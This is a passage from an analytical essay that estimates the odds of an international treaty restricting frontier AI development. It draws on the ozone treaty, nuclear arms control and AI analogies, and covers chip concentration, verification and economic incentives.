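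The reply was reasonable at the time, but it is much less convincing now. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that Chinese developers have become especially important suppliers of open-weight models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that American companies are moving work to Chinese models to save money. One developer estimated that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on the Chinese model DeepSeek.

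The number of producers depends on what a treaty would restrict. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that progress at the frontier comes mainly from more computing power, while better techniques make existing abilities cheaper for everyone. A treaty on the next generation of models would therefore have to bind only a few companies with enormous data centres, while one on what AI can already do would have to reach a great many people.

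Chip making is even more concentrated than CFC production was. Scher estimates that about three factories in the world make all the main processors for advanced AI chips. If he is right, inspectors could count the chips as they left the factories. This concentration is AI's most favourable feature, and fossil fuels had no equivalent.

Today's AI is a partial substitute for superintelligence. Scher's draft treaty would ban large training runs, but people could keep using existing models and running small experiments as long as nobody had trained a dangerous model. Existing models may be good enough for a hospital or an accountant, but they would not satisfy a company whose investors are paying for superintelligence.

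AI seems to differ most from ozone in how much companies stand to gain by carrying on. Solomon said on Your Undivided Attention that the chemical companies didn't fight very hard for CFCs because the product wasn't a big money-maker and they liked inventing new ones, whereas AI companies see "enormous amounts of money" to be made. She concluded, with regret, that AI would need more public pressure than ozone did. One of the hosts replied that building this pressure would be difficult because most people don't understand what AI is.

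Scher similarly compared the market for CFCs in the 1980s, which he put at about $10 billion, with the value of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, which he put at $4 trillion. This exaggerates the difference because it compares the size of a market with a company's stock market value. Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2025 were about $130 billion, or 13 times the CFC figure before allowing for inflation. That is still a large gap, even without the rest of the industry.

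Military interest adds to the gain. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. No army needed CFCs to keep up with a rival. The military cases in the table have the highest success rate, but the two successes involved weapons that armies did not expect to miss much, which is not true of AI.

Some advocates reject this reading of the incentives. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence would kill whoever built it along with everyone else, so a government that understood this would expect to lose by cheating. But governments will act on the gain they expect, so the argument works only if leaders believe it. The same page concedes that a reckless leader might go ahead if the odds seemed to be 95 per cent for great wealth and power and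 5 per cent for killing everyone.

Some developers' views seem to be changing. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed shared limits on what AI systems can do. Developers would not cross them until they had become measurably better at understanding and monitoring AI. This is a little like DuPont's 1986 support for an international freeze, which came before the treaty and made the treaty easier to reach. But Fauchet, an engineering professor, expects voluntary limits to reward whichever company ignores them.

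Verification would be easy for some parts of an AI treaty and very hard for others. According to Scher, one common AI chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them is easy to detect. His draft would also cover clusters of as few as eight such chips, which together cost $200,000 to $300,000 and would be much easier to hide. He considers the ban on AI research one of the weakest parts of the plan, because nobody has a good way to check it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives a cautiously optimistic assessment of verification for large-scale AI development. The strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, although weaker early versions had significant ones.

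AI has caused some visible harm, but not the catastrophe that advocates fear most. Solomon, who called AI "a brand new wild frontier", doubts that the public is frightened enough to demand limits. The blinding laser case shows that a harm can persuade people before it happens if they can picture it, but a loss of control over AI is harder to picture than being blinded.

Applying Laplace's rule to the results for the six commercial cases gives starting estimates of roughly 13, 25 and 38 per cent, depending on the standard used. The very high gain from AI is a reason to go lower, and the narrow supply of chips is a reason to go higher. A range of 5 to 30 per cent seems defensible, and a more exact figure would need further justification.

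This range is compatible with Scher's modest use of the ozone treaty, but harder to reconcile with the red lines campaigners' claim that humanity consistently meets such challenges.

### If nothing is enough like AI

A sceptic could say that AI belongs to no useful class. None of the ten technologies could write software, advise a general and help to design its own successor. Solomon wondered what people could compare AI with, and suggested the arrival of the internet. Her hosts thought the emergence of an intelligent species might be closer, but that has happened so rarely that it is little help in forecasting.

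People disagree about what AI is like. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies, including a brain, a slave, an alien, electricity, a weapon and a pollutant. Each draws attention to different policies. Treating AI as a product makes safety standards seem natural, while treating it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons makes people think about races and proliferation.

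Maas argues that an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This seems too generous when someone uses the analogy to make a forecast, because forecasts can be wrong. But his practical advice is sound. He suggests asking which features of AI an analogy brings out, which it hides, what other analogies were available and what each would mean for regulation. The ozone comparison fairly clearly brings out the small number of producers and the shared danger, and hides the military value of AI and the fact that people can copy it.

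The objection is also stronger for some questions than for others. There may be no reference class at all for what a superintelligent machine would do. But governments' past behaviour is relevant evidence about whether they will agree to limit something valuable, even if the technology is new, because they still have the same rivalries, legislatures and short electoral terms. That evidence would become less relevant if AI changed how governments make decisions, or frightened them more than anything had before.

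*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) offers a way to use several imperfect classes of precedent together. It compares AI with nuclear and biological weapons because of the possible risk of extinction, and with environmental problems because restrictions may mean giving up short-term economic benefits. A forecaster could make a separate estimate from each group and report both. Any gap between the two would be a fair measure of how uncertain the forecast is.

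Precedents can also be useful without supporting any forecast. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found three uses of the comparison that don't depend on a close similarity between AI and nuclear weapons, which critics often say is lacking.

The nuclear precedent supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe how nuclear weapons and AI differ. It also makes bold proposals respectable, because serious people once made equally bold ones. After the Second World War, for example, the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan that an international body should control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. This is a warning that a treaty that locks in one country's lead in AI may well fail for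 the same reason.

These uses have their own dangers. *Analysis of key AI analogies* recommends analogies for exploring an uncertain future when nobody has a model of it yet, but warns that relying on a single one creates blind spots and overconfidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sets a good example of how to limit a comparison. It discusses how oil and tobacco companies misrepresented important data, then states that it is not suggesting AI companies have the same motives. An advocate who mentions ozone could easily add a similar sentence.

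Treaty drafters can learn from mistakes in earlier rules, even rules on quite different subjects. Maas describes American export rules of the 1990s that set thresholds for "high-performance computers" as if the technology would not advance. Scher's limits on computing power could become outdated in the same way, so a treaty would need an easy procedure for changing them, like the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure.

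They can also learn from what earlier treaties left out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examined how treaties end, looking at a range of agreements that included the main nuclear treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol. These agreements have rules for how a country can leave, but none sets conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. A pause meant to last only until AI is safe would need such conditions, and its drafters would have to write them without a precedent.
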